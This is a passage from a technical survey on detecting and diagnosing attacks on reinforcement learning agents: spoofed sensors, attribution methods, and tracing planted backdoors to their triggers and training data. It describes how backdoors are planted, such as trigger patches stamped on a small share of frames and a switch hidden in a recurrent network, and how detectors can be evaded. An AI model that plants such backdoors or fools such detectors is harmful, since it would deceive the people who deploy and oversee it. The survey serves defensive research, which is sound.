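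The other half assumes most of its conclusion. One of the theorem's conditions is that a triggered step lies farther from its nearest inducing point than a clean step does, by some margin $\delta$. Since the variance roughly measures distance from the inducing points, this nearly assumes that triggered steps have a higher variance. Whether an actual backdoor meets the condition depends on the attacker. Guo and Huang's plots of the network's internal features show triggered steps well apart from clean ones, which supports the condition only for the triggers they tested.

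The proof also has gaps. It assumes the triggered step is farther from every inducing point, although the condition covers only the nearest. It then infers that smaller similarities always mean a smaller reduction in variance, which is false when inducing points resemble each other. For example, if two inducing points have a similarity of 0.9, a step with similarities of 0.6 and 0.6 to them gets a reduction of 0.38. A step with similarities of 0.55 and 0.3 is farther from both but gets a reduction of 0.50, so it looks more familiar. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why PolicyGuard should often work, and the evidence that it does has to come from the experiments.

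### How many alarms are true?

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which is the share of steps that are compromised. Guo and Huang tested on equal numbers of clean and triggered steps. They report recall and a false-positive rate for one test, against a recent backdoor attack called Q-Inception. In Pong, PolicyGuard flagged 75.3% of triggered steps and 10.1% of clean ones.

Suppose that an agent runs for 10,000 steps and that 1% of them are compromised. Of the 100 compromised steps, PolicyGuard flags about 75. Of the 9,900 clean steps, it flags about 1,000. The precision, the share of alarms that are true, is therefore

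$$\frac{0.753 \times 0.01}{0.753 \times 0.01 + 0.101 \times 0.99} \approx 0.07$$

A detector with 88% precision on test data split equally between compromised and clean steps would raise mostly false alarms when compromised steps are rare. If 1% of steps are compromised, about 93 alarms in 100 are false. If only one step in a thousand is compromised, the precision falls below 1%. For half of the alarms to be true at a base rate of 1%, with the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.8%.

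The curvature test has an advantage because its threshold fixes the false-positive rate at 1%. It found 85% of Carlini–Wagner perturbations in Pong, so at the same base rate of 1%, about 46% of its alarms would be true. The two detectors were tested on different attacks, so this doesn't make the curvature test the better one, but it does show how much the threshold affects the share of alarms that are true.

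A defender could also borrow the idea behind CUSUM and raise an alarm only after several suspicious steps in a row. The backdoored agents needed at least seven bad steps to fail, so there would be time to wait. If PolicyGuard's errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur at about one clean step in a thousand. But consecutive scores share most of the same history through $h_t$, so an unusual but harmless event is likely to raise several of them together. The defender would have to measure how often that happens in clean runs before relying on the rule.

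## Which sensors or parts of the observation were altered?

An alarm marks a time step, but the observation at that step may contain dozens of sensor readings or thousands of pixels, and the attacker may have altered only a few of them. An investigator needs something to compare each value with to find the altered ones. A robot often has several sensors whose readings should agree, so they can be checked against each other. An image usually comes from a single camera, so researchers have more often measured which pixels influenced the agent's action, but these may not be the pixels the attacker changed.

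### Comparing redundant sensors

Suppose the corridor robot measures its distance along the corridor in three ways, with its position sensor, wheel odometry and a laser aimed at the end wall. At step 3 the true distance is 3.

| Corrupted sensors | Position | Odometry | Laser | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3, and the vote correctly blames the position sensor |
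| Position and odometry, with matching values | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6, and the vote wrongly blames the laser |
| Position and odometry, with different values | 6 | 9 | 3 | No majority |

The readings 6, 6 and 3 would also appear if the robot were in cell 6 and the attacker had corrupted only the laser. No method can distinguish two situations that produce identical readings, so the vote is safe only if the defender can assume that at most one sensor is corrupt. If the robot has only two sensors and they disagree, the defender can't tell which to trust, even if only one is corrupt.

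Matching false readings can fool groups of drones that check their satellite positions against each other. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) points out that an attacker can shift every drone's position by the same amount, which leaves the relative positions unchanged. The remedy is to give some trusted drones an independent position reference. In a simulation with eight vehicles, this reduced the error for drones without a reference from about 10 metres to 0.39 metres.

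An analyst can also compare sensor readings with the agent's own commands. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes an attack in which false satellite signals make a drone's altitude reading too high, so the drone descends and eventually lands. The mismatch between the altitude readings and the commands the drone has carried out exposes the attack.

### Secure state estimation

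Sensors do not have to measure the same quantity to check each other. Over several steps, a position sensor and a speedometer constrain each other too. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupt sensors a defender can tolerate in a system of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + e_t$$

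Here $x_t$ is the true state, $y_t$ holds the readings of $p$ sensors, and $e_t$ holds whatever the attacker adds to them. The defender knows the matrices $A$ and $C$, and there is no noise. The attacker can add any values to the readings of at most $q$ sensors, but the set of corrupt sensors stays the same throughout the record. The equations omit the agent's actions because known inputs don't change the result. A neural network could therefore choose the actions, as long as the defender records them and the physical system itself is linear.

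The defender can recover the state from $T$ steps of readings exactly when, for every nonzero vector $z$,

$$\left| \mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z) \right| > 2q$$

The support, supp, is the set of sensors with a nonzero entry. If $z$ is the difference between two possible starting states, the left side counts the sensors whose readings would ever differ between those states. Suppose only $2q$ sensors distinguish state $a$ from state $b$. The true state is $a$, and the attacker makes $q$ of these sensors report what they would report in state $b$. The readings then fit state $b$ with the other $q$ sensors corrupted as well as they fit state $a$ with the first $q$ corrupted. If more than $2q$ sensors distinguish every pair of states, the attacker cannot create this ambiguity. Once the defender knows the state, they can subtract the correct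 readings from the received ones to get $e_t$, whose nonzero entries identify the altered sensors.

Any change in the robot's position affects all three of its distance sensors, so the condition allows one corrupt sensor, as in the table. In general, the number of corrupt sensors $q$ must be less than half the total number of sensors $p$. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems reach the maximum under this limit, which is one corrupt sensor out of three or four and two out of five or six.

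"Almost all" can be misleading, because real systems often have the structure that makes them exceptions. Suppose the robot has two position sensors and a speedometer. Two states with the same speed but different positions differ in only two sensors, which is too few to tell the states apart if one sensor may be corrupt. If one position sensor has read 3 cells too high for the entire record, nothing in the record shows which of the two is wrong. But if the offset begins partway through, that sensor jumps from 2 to 6 while the speedometer shows one cell per step, which identifies it as the corrupt sensor, assuming there is only one. It can therefore be possible to locate a corrupt sensor from a record that begins before the attack, but not from one that begins later.

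The exact method looks for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that could explain the record. This search is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, which minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors that have them. For three distance readings at one step, it picks the median, so readings of 6, 3 and 3 give 3. This method needs a stronger condition than the exact one, that no $q$ sensors account for half or more of the total difference between any two states. A single very sensitive sensor can violate this condition even when the exact method would succeed.

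When too many sensors may be corrupt to identify the state exactly, the defender can sometimes still narrow it down. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) summarises the three cases for up to $s$ corrupt sensors. If the defender could still work out the state after losing any $2s$ sensors, which is equivalent to the condition above, only the true state fits the readings. If they could do so after losing any $s$ sensors but not any $2s$, a finite number of states fit. Otherwise, infinitely many states may fit.

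Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, use the intermediate case to protect a drone without identifying the corrupt sensor. The drone has two copies of each position and velocity reading, so one false copy creates several plausible states. Bounded measurement noise widens each of these into a small region. The filter then chooses the action closest to the intended one that is safe in all of them, if such an action exists. In tests on a real drone, false position readings pushed it out of its permitted area, and the filter brought it back. But the second copy was an exact duplicate of the first, so the tests did not include the ordinary disagreement between two independent sensors. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems.

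### Diagnosing spoofed drones and rovers

Dash and colleagues built a system called DeLorean that identifies spoofed sensors while a vehicle is moving, as they describe in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022). A separate detector first raises an alarm. For each physical quantity, such as altitude or roll angle, DeLorean then measures two changes:

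$$e_t = |x_t - x_{t-1}|, \qquad e_{t-1} = |x_{t-2} - x_{t-3}|$$

If both changes exceed a threshold $\delta$, DeLorean attributes the attack to the type of sensor that supplies the quantity. The threshold is the median change in attack-free missions plus three standard deviations, and requiring two large changes helps filter out brief disturbances. Dash and colleagues present the method as causal inference on a factor graph, a model that breaks a joint probability into smaller factors. Each factor here is either 0 or 1, so the inference is equivalent to applying the threshold rule.

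Dash and colleagues tested DeLorean on three real drones, a real rover and two simulated vehicles. The five sensor types were satellite positioning, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and barometer. They lacked the equipment for physical attacks, so they imitated them in software by adding offsets to the readings, such as 5 to 50 metres for satellite positions. In simulation, DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors in every case when the attacker targeted one or two types, and in 90% of cases with three or four. Three simpler methods, which compare each quantity with a model's prediction at the latest step only, averaged between 56% and 62.5%. On the real vehicles, DeLorean averaged between 92% and 98%.

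The false-positive rate is less certain because each method was tested on only 20 simulated missions with wind and no attack. DeLorean wrongly blamed a sensor in one mission (5%), compared with 15 to 20% for the other methods. On the real vehicles, the rate was 2 to 6%.

The rule also depends on how the false readings change over time. The corridor robot's distance readings are 1, 2, 6, 7 and 4. With a threshold of 2, the rule blames the position sensor only at step 5, after the readings have changed by 4 (from 2 to 6) and by 3 (from 7 to 4). By then the attacker has stopped and the robot has turned towards the stairwell. If the offset had stayed constant for longer, the rule would not have blamed the sensor, because there would have been only one large change at a time. This problem may matter less on a drone, whose filters can spread a jump over several samples.

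Detectors that compare readings with predictions work well against sudden offsets but miss gradual ones until they have grown large, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025). Dash and colleagues measured the delay for the detector that activates DeLorean. It raised the alarm within 3.3 seconds when the attacker drifted all sensors at once, but took up to 15 to 18 seconds when only the satellite position drifted.

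*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) tracks the probability that each sensor is under attack instead of applying a fixed rule. It starts from a map of which sensors contribute to which estimated quantities. Suppose a wheel encoder and a camera both contribute to a position estimate, but only the camera contributes to an angle estimate. Suppose also that each sensor has a 10% prior probability of attack, and that an estimate raises an alert with 90% probability if one of its sensors is under attack and with 5% probability otherwise. If the position estimate raises an alert and the angle estimate does not, Bayes' rule gives a 63% probability that the encoder is under attack and 7% for the camera. The missing angle alert makes an attack on the camera less likely, because such an attack would probably have triggered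 both alerts.

If the probability for a sensor stays in an uncertain middle range, the controller can probe. It considers two hypotheses, that the sensor is sound and that it isn't. Among the actions that are safe under both, it chooses the one for which they predict the most different readings. Andersson and Dán measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also determines CUSUM's detection delay, so a good probe provides evidence sooner. Probing works only if the effect of an action depends on the state. A robot unsure whether it is in cell 4 or cell 7 learns nothing from driving forward one cell, since both hypotheses predict the same change. In experiments on an inverted pendulum, the method did better than estimators that only give less weight to outliers.

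None of these three projects tested diagnosis with a learned policy. Robotic vehicles like those in Dash and colleagues' study typically use PID controllers, which correct errors by a fixed formula. Tan and colleagues used PX4, a standard autopilot, and Andersson and Dán used a conventional tracking controller. Work on learned controllers tends not to identify which sensor was altered. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a drone's policy on a summary of its sensor history that is meant to withstand false readings from any sensor. *MDRC* (2026), a defence for traffic-signal controllers, relies on a separate detector to activate it and doesn't require information about the type of corruption.

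In principle, DeLorean's diagnosis could run alongside a learned policy, because it needs only the vehicle's estimated states. But it sets its thresholds from the vehicle's normal movements, so a policy that manoeuvres abruptly would raise them and make small attacks easier to hide.

### Which features influenced the action?

An agent that acts on images has no second sensor for each pixel. The available tools are mostly attribution methods, which score each input feature by its influence on the network's output. If $f_a(o)$ is the network's score for action $a$ given observation $o$, the gradient saliency of feature $i$ is

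$$S_i(o) = \left| \frac{\partial f_a(o)}{\partial o_i} \right|$$

Saliency measures how strongly a tiny change to a feature would change the score. One gradient calculation covers every pixel, but the result can be badly misleading about larger changes. Suppose the corridor robot turns left when the score $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - (x - 7)^2$ is positive, where $x$ is the first number in its reading. It then turns only at cell 7. The derivative, $-2(x - 7)$, is zero at the false reading of 7, so the number that sent the robot towards the stairwell has zero saliency.

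Shapley values measure the effect of having a feature at all. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Let $F$ be the set of features and $v(C)$ the output when only the features in $C$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F| - |C| - 1)!}{|F|!} \left[ v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \right]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in output when $i$ is added to the known features, over all orders in which the features can be added. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties form a majority, so each party has a Shapley value of one third. Similarly, a faint patch of an image can be as influential as a bright one.

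For the robot's turn at step 4, the output is the probability of turning left. A clean run passes through seven cells and the robot turns in one of them, so the probability is 1/7 when the first number is unknown. It rises to 1 when the first number is known to be 7. The Shapley value of the first number is therefore 6/7, and that of the second, which the policy ignores, is 0. This answer is better than the gradient's, but the values would be the same if the robot had really reached cell 7. Shapley values and gradient saliency both use only the policy and the received observation, so they can't distinguish a false 7 from a true one.

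Shapley values also depend on how the investigator fills in unknown features. The investigator can draw them from their overall distribution or from their distribution given the known features. Suppose the robot also receives an odometry reading, which the policy ignores but always matches the position reading in clean runs. With the second method, the odometry gets half the credit for a genuine turn, because knowing it reveals the position reading. The investigator could therefore end up examining a sensor that the policy never uses.

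Beechey and colleagues distinguish between influence on the agent's behaviour, on its outcomes and on its predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning failed to explain outcomes. An attack can affect these very differently. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked a learned controller for a building's battery. Their simplest attack changed the controller's action at nearly every observation but had a relatively small effect on power consumption. (The controller's 31 features also illustrate the cost of exact Shapley values, since they have more than two billion subsets.)

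Beechey and colleagues' framework assumes that the agent observes the true state. Under attack, the observation differs from the true state, so an investigator has to decide which one an explanation refers to.

### Recovering from attacks with attention maps

In *BARReL*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) tried to use influence for defence. To an agent's image-processing network, they added an attention module that learns a map of the regions that matter for the agent's decisions. When the agent runs, the defence multiplies the output of an early layer by this map, which keeps activity in important regions and suppresses it elsewhere, including whatever the attacker added there. The method recovers the network's internal activations, not the original image.

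The tests used three Atari games and perturbed the entire frame, by at most 0.05 per pixel in the results below. Each score is an average over ten episodes. The scores without an attack are for the network used in the defence, and those without recovery are for the best of four undefended networks.

| Game | Score without attack | Attacked, no recovery | Attacked, with recovery | Original action restored |
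|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 97 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 36% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,826 | 504 | 687 | 22% |
| Space Invaders | 735 | 167 | 170 | 3% |

The recovery is weak, which isn't surprising because masking removes the perturbation only from the regions that matter least. The map also doesn't show which pixels the attacker altered. In these tests the attacker targeted the whole frame, but the map highlights only the regions relevant to the network's output.

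The attack can also distort the attention map. In the sample frames that Bykovets and colleagues show, the perturbation is clearly visible in both the attention maps and the activations. The maps were also generally unsuitable for recovery unless training included some attacked frames. They left adaptive attacks to future work, so this distortion was a side effect of an attacker who didn't know about the defence. A deliberate attack on the map would probably do more damage. The network computes the map from the corrupted image, so an attacker with access to the network can search for a perturbation that changes the action but keeps the map looking normal. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used the same kind of search to evade their own curvature test.

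### Telling an altered feature from an influential one

To show that a feature was altered, an investigator needs evidence of what its value should have been. This can come from another sensor, a prediction or the feature's own history. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that, with a carefully chosen limit on the perturbations, the distribution of altered observations did not differ significantly from that of clean ones, but the distribution of changes from one observation to the next clearly did. They compared whole observations, so their result shows that something was altered but not which feature.

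The investigator needs a separate test to determine whether the suspicious value influenced the agent's action. This involves replacing the value with the expected one and checking whether the action changes. For the corridor robot, the expected value comes from the odometry.

| Situation | Position reading | Odometry | Action on the reading | Action on the odometry | Altered? | Changed the action? |
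|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 of the attack | 6 | 3 | straight on | straight on | yes | no |
| Step 4 of the attack | 7 | 4 | turn left | straight on | yes | yes |
| Genuine arrival at cell 7 | 7 | 7 | turn left | turn left | no | no |

Shapley values can do this for many features at once if the investigator fills in unknown features with their expected values instead of averages. At step 4, the position reading gets a value of 1. On a genuine arrival it gets 0, because the received and expected values are the same. For images, the expected values could come from a next-frame predictor like Lin and colleagues', and using image patches as features would keep the number of subsets manageable. However, ordinary prediction errors would look like small alterations, and earlier false frames could contaminate the predictions and hide real alterations.

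## How is a planted backdoor traced to its trigger and its training data?

To trace a backdoor, an investigator has to discover which pattern or event triggers the agent's harmful behaviour. Comparing sensor readings with their expected values may not reveal this trigger, because it can be a real event that the sensors report correctly, such as an opponent standing still. Once investigators know the trigger, they can search the record of a run for the steps at which it appeared. If they also have the training record, they can look for the experience that planted the behaviour.

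### Two policies in one network

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, describe a backdoored agent as a combination of two policies:

$$\pi_{\text{backdoor}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if the trigger is active} \\ \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{win}}$ is an ordinary policy for winning the game and $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ is a policy for losing it. The state $s$ has to include whether the trigger is active, so the agent needs some memory of the trigger if the trigger can disappear before the agent fails.

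By itself, this formula fits any agent with a weakness, since the "trigger" could be any situation in which it plays badly. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, add conditions on performance. Let $R(\pi, E)$ be a policy's expected total reward in the clean environment $E$, and let $\tilde{E}$ be the same environment with the trigger present. The attacker wants a policy $\tilde{\pi}$ that compares with a normally trained policy $\pi^*$ as follows:

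$$|R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde{\pi}, E)| < \epsilon_1, \qquad R(\pi^*, E) - R(\tilde{\pi}, \tilde{E}) \text{ large}, \qquad |R(\pi^*, E) - R(\pi^*, \tilde{E})| < \epsilon_2$$

A backdoored agent performs normally without the trigger and badly with it, while a normal agent performs about equally well either way. The comparison with a normal agent distinguishes a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. For example, if a strange movement by an opponent defeats every agent trained on a game, its success against one agent is not evidence that anyone tampered with that agent.

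### A patch of pixels and a motionless opponent

Kiourti and colleagues' trigger is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of an Atari agent's latest frame. Each pixel of the stamped frame is

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = (1 - \lambda_{ij})\, s_{ij} + \lambda_{ij}\, \Delta_{ij}$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\Delta$ is the patch's shade. During training, the attacker stamps a small share of the frames at regular intervals. On half of these, the attacker forces the agent to take a target action and gives a reward of 1. On the other half, the attacker forces a different action and gives −1. The punishments matter because if every action on a stamped frame earned a reward, the agent would learn that stamped frames are good in general, and the target action would have no advantage over the others.

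Kiourti and colleagues planted a backdoor by stamping the trigger on just 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%. They also planted backdoors by altering only the observations and rewards, without forcing any actions.

Wang and colleagues' attack, BackdooRL, works in two-player games where the attacker cannot alter the victim's observations but can control its opponent. Their trigger was the opponent standing still. They first trained $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ to maximise

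$$\sum_t \gamma^t (c - r_t), \qquad c < 0$$

where $r_t$ is the normal reward and the constant $c$ penalises every extra step, so that the policy loses quickly. They then generated games with a program that switched between the two policies, and trained a recurrent network to imitate the results. This hides the switch among the network's weights, where a user can't find it by reading the code. In four games, the trigger reduced the victim's winning rate by 17% to 37%.

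The two triggers leave different traces in a record. Kiourti and colleagues measured how long the patch had to stay on screen before the agent lost a life, so the trigger and the bad actions occurred at the same steps. In BackdooRL, the opponent can return to normal play while the victim's network retains the trigger in memory and the victim continues to lose. The trigger then appears only briefly, before most of the bad decisions, and an investigator who examines only the moment the victim falls will miss it.

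### How SHINE recovers a trigger from failed episodes

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from episodes of an agent that may have a backdoor, including some that ended in failure. The defender does not know whether, when or where a trigger appeared. SHINE first looks for the steps at which a trigger was probably active, then for the features those steps share.

To find the steps, SHINE uses EDGE, the same reward-predicting model from which PolicyGuard takes its uncertainty estimates. For an episode with final reward $y$, the model is

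$$f \mid X \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; \alpha_t^2 K_t + \alpha_e^2 K_e\right), \qquad y \mid f \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_t w_t f_t,\; \sigma^2\Big)$$

The matrix $K_t$ holds the similarities between steps, $K_e$ holds the similarities between whole episodes, and $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_e$ set the relative importance of the two matrices. Each step gets a number $f_t$ and a weight $w_t$, which measures how much the step contributes to the prediction. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model predicts the probability of each instead. SHINE selects the steps with the largest weights in the failed episodes, on the assumption that the trigger caused the actions that lost the game.

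SHINE then looks for a mask that hides as many features as possible at the selected steps without changing the agent's actions. Each entry $m_j$ of the mask is 1 with probability $\theta_j$ and 0 otherwise. Apart from an approximation explained below, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)} \, \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\theta)} \left[ \log \pi(a \mid s \odot m) \right] - \lambda R(\theta)$$

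The symbol $\odot$ means feature-by-feature multiplication, so a mask entry of 0 replaces the feature with zero. The first term favours masks under which the policy still takes the recorded action $a$, and the penalty $R(\theta)$ pushes the probabilities of unneeded features towards zero. Gradients cannot pass through a binary choice, so SHINE uses a smooth approximation of the mask during the search. Finally, it averages the features that the mask keeps over the selected steps. If an opponent's behaviour forms the trigger, SHINE instead averages a sequence of consecutive steps across episodes.

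Suppose the corridor robot also reads its battery level, which a normal policy would ignore, and an attacker has trained it to turn left whenever the battery reads exactly 77%. Three runs end with a wrong turn:

| Run | Reading (distance, offset, battery) | Action | Action with only the distance visible | Action with only the battery visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 77) | turn left | straight on | turn left |
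| 2 | (4, 0, 77) | turn left | straight on | turn left |
| 3 | (5, 0, 77) | turn left | straight on | turn left |

A mask that keeps only the battery reproduces all three turns, and what remains averages 77. But if the selected steps had included a proper turn at cell 7 with the battery at 60%, the mask would also have had to keep the distance, and the recovered trigger would have contained a harmless feature. SHINE therefore has to select the steps first. When Yuan and colleagues skipped the selection in Pong, the recovered trigger was less accurate, and retraining the agent against it gave an average score of 0.11 instead of 0.73.

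SHINE needs the policy network and episodes from the poisoned environment, including failures that the trigger caused, but it does not need a clean environment. It assumes that there is only one backdoor and that a patch trigger always has the same shape and location. It also discards any recovered patch that covers more than a small share of the features, such as 5%.

### How accurate is the recovered trigger?

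Yuan and colleagues measured fidelity by the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of the recovered trigger. SHINE scored at least 0.997 in three Atari games, 0.936 in a cooperative StarCraft task and between 0.930 and 0.981 in three two-player games. In Pong, 20 failed episodes and 180 successful ones were enough for a score of 0.978. Neural Cleanse scored below 0.3 in the Atari games, but FeatureRE, a newer method from image classification, came close to SHINE there, with scores between 0.93 and 0.96.

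These scores are for identifying the trigger's features. In Guo and Huang's tests, SHINE's average AUROC for locating the steps where the trigger appeared was only about 0.8. SHINE can still identify the features because it needs only a sample of triggered steps, and averaging reduces the effect of a few wrong ones. An investigator who has the trigger can then compare it with every observation in the record, which should locate a fixed patch better than the weights do. SHINE makes this comparison when it retrains an agent, to separate clean observations from poisoned ones.

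The fidelity figures need independent confirmation. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Sze-Ann Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) could not match SHINE's reported Atari performance, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author.

The assumption of a fixed trigger can also fail. Yuan and colleagues tried to train a Pong agent to respond to a patch that moved around the screen, but the trigger reduced its score by at most 30%. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) had more success with a related idea. It generates a different pattern for each targeted state and attacks only in states where the target action would greatly reduce the agent's future reward. It poisoned 0.003% of the training steps and succeeded almost every time. SHINE might still select the right steps, since they are the ones that greatly reduce reward, but no single mask would fit them all. Yuan and colleagues suggest computing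 a separate mask for each state, which would lose some of the benefit of looking for features common to many steps.

### Finding a trigger before anyone has used it

A defender who wants to check an agent before deployment has no failed episodes to explain. Xuan Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, exploit the false rewards that attackers use in training. These also affect the agent's value network, which learns to predict a high return when the trigger is present. BIRD therefore searches for a small change $\Delta$ to the agent's observations that makes the predicted return as high as possible:

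$$\max_\Delta \; \mathbb{E}_s \left[ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s + \Delta)\, Q(s + \Delta, a) \right] - \lambda_1 \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 - \lambda_2 R_{\text{smooth}}(\Delta)$$

The penalties favour a small, compact patch over scattered noise. BIRD then adds $\Delta$ to the observations in a clean environment and measures the actual reward. A backdoored agent should do much worse, even though its value network predicts a high reward. A clean agent's value network has learned from true rewards, so adding $\Delta$ should improve the agent's performance or leave it unchanged. BIRD reports a backdoor if the reward falls by at least 90% of the largest difference possible in that environment.

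Xuan Chen and colleagues tested this rule on five backdoored and five clean agents per task. BIRD's F1 score was 0.91 in the Atari game Qbert and 1.0 in a StarCraft task. In You Shall Not Pass, a game in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another, it was 0.67, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten agents.

The restored trigger can also differ from the true one. When Xuan Chen and colleagues retrained Qbert agents to resist the restored trigger, without resetting any neurons, the true trigger still reduced the agents' average score to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who supplies the agent could replace the poisoned value network with a clean one.

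Junfeng Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PolicyCleanse*, do without the value network. They train an opponent to find actions that make the victim's reward collapse. The opponent acts for $N$ steps and then stands still for 50 more while the method observes the victim. The training objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \; -\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t^{\text{victim}} + \gamma^N R_{\text{end}}$$

where $R_{\text{end}}$ is positive if the victim fails during the observation period and negative otherwise. The wait is necessary because a triggered agent's total reward may not be clearly abnormal until about 40 steps have passed.

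The search's success depends on the starting conditions of the game, which a random seed determines. PolicyCleanse found a trigger under at least 11.6% of seeds for four-legged agents and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a defender would need 38 independent seeds for a 99% chance of finding a trigger. In a separate test on 50 agents, three seeds were enough, which implies a much higher success rate for those agents. With enough seeds, PolicyCleanse correctly classified all the backdoored and clean agents.

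In some games, the actions it found looked similar to the attacker's trigger. In others, they looked quite different but still made the agent fail. Finding such actions is enough to show that an agent is unsafe. It is harder to tell whether someone used the backdoor in a particular game, because the record of that game may contain the true trigger and nothing that resembles the substitute.

Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method familiar from programs that play board games. The search builds a tree of possible opponent actions, simulates the consequences and explores the most damaging branches further. With some probability it tries a random action, and otherwise it tries one close to the most damaging action found so far. It updates the estimated damage of an action $a$ in state $s$ by

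$$\hat{Q}(s, a) \leftarrow -r^{\text{victim}} + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Because of the maximum, a single disastrous continuation is enough to draw the search towards the actions that lead there. A patch trigger counts as a sequence of length one.

Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues ran each search with 500 seeds, for up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows the share of seeds for which each method found a trigger. The last three rows are for a simulated mobile network, with backdoors that differ in how readily they respond to their triggers.

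| Backdoored agent | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| Four-legged agent | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Network, high responsiveness | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Network, moderate responsiveness | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| Network, minimal responsiveness | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

For the four-legged agent, random search did as well as PolicyCleanse, so that backdoor is a weak test of either. The minimally responsive network backdoor is a better test, and Plan2Cleanse has a large advantage on it. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents, even though its search accepts any sequence that causes a serious failure, including one that exploits an ordinary weakness. In Atari games, it identifies only the region of the screen that influences the agent, not the exact patch. A search that finds nothing does not prove that an agent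 is clean, since a rare trigger may lie outside the branches explored.

The four methods suit defenders with different kinds of access. This table lists what each needs to find a trigger:

| Method | Policy network's weights | Value network | Environment | Poisoned episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | yes | no | the poisoned one | yes, including failures |
| BIRD | yes | yes | a clean one | no |
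| PolicyCleanse | no | no | one in which the defender controls the opponent | no |
| Plan2Cleanse | no | no | a simulator | no |

A defender who can only query a supplier's agent is limited to PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse, and needs the agent's weights to retrain it after using PolicyCleanse. After an incident, SHINE has an advantage because it works from episodes in which the attacker used the real trigger.

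### Which training data planted the behaviour?

A victim who bought a trained agent usually has no training record to search. Tracing a backdoor to its training data is more practical for someone who trained the agent themselves in an environment an attacker had tampered with, as in Kiourti and colleagues' attack without forced actions. If they have recovered a fixed patch as the trigger, they can search the stored training frames for it. Without a usable trigger, they have to work backwards from the agent's behaviour.

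Some backdoors can't be traced to training data because they weren't planted through it. Sze-Ann Chen and colleagues mention InfrectroRL, an attack by Vyas and colleagues that directly edits the weights of a trained agent.

In supervised learning, influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example were missing, without training the model again. Suppose that training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples and arrives at parameters $\theta$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the behaviour under investigation, such as the log-probability of a harmful action. Removing example $z$ changes it by approximately

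$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ measures how the loss on the example changes with the parameters. The inverse of $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, converts this gradient into a shift in the parameters, and $\nabla f$ converts the shift into a change in behaviour. For example, a model that estimates the average of 0, 0, 0 and 4 with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ has $\theta = 1$ and $H = 1$. The gradient for the example 4 is −3, so the formula predicts that removing this example will change the estimate by −0.75, while the actual change is −1.

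Poisoned data make this harder because they are redundant. If an attacker has stamped the trigger on 20,000 frames, removing one leaves 19,999 that train the agent to respond the same way, so an investigator may have to remove a whole group of frames to see the behaviour change.

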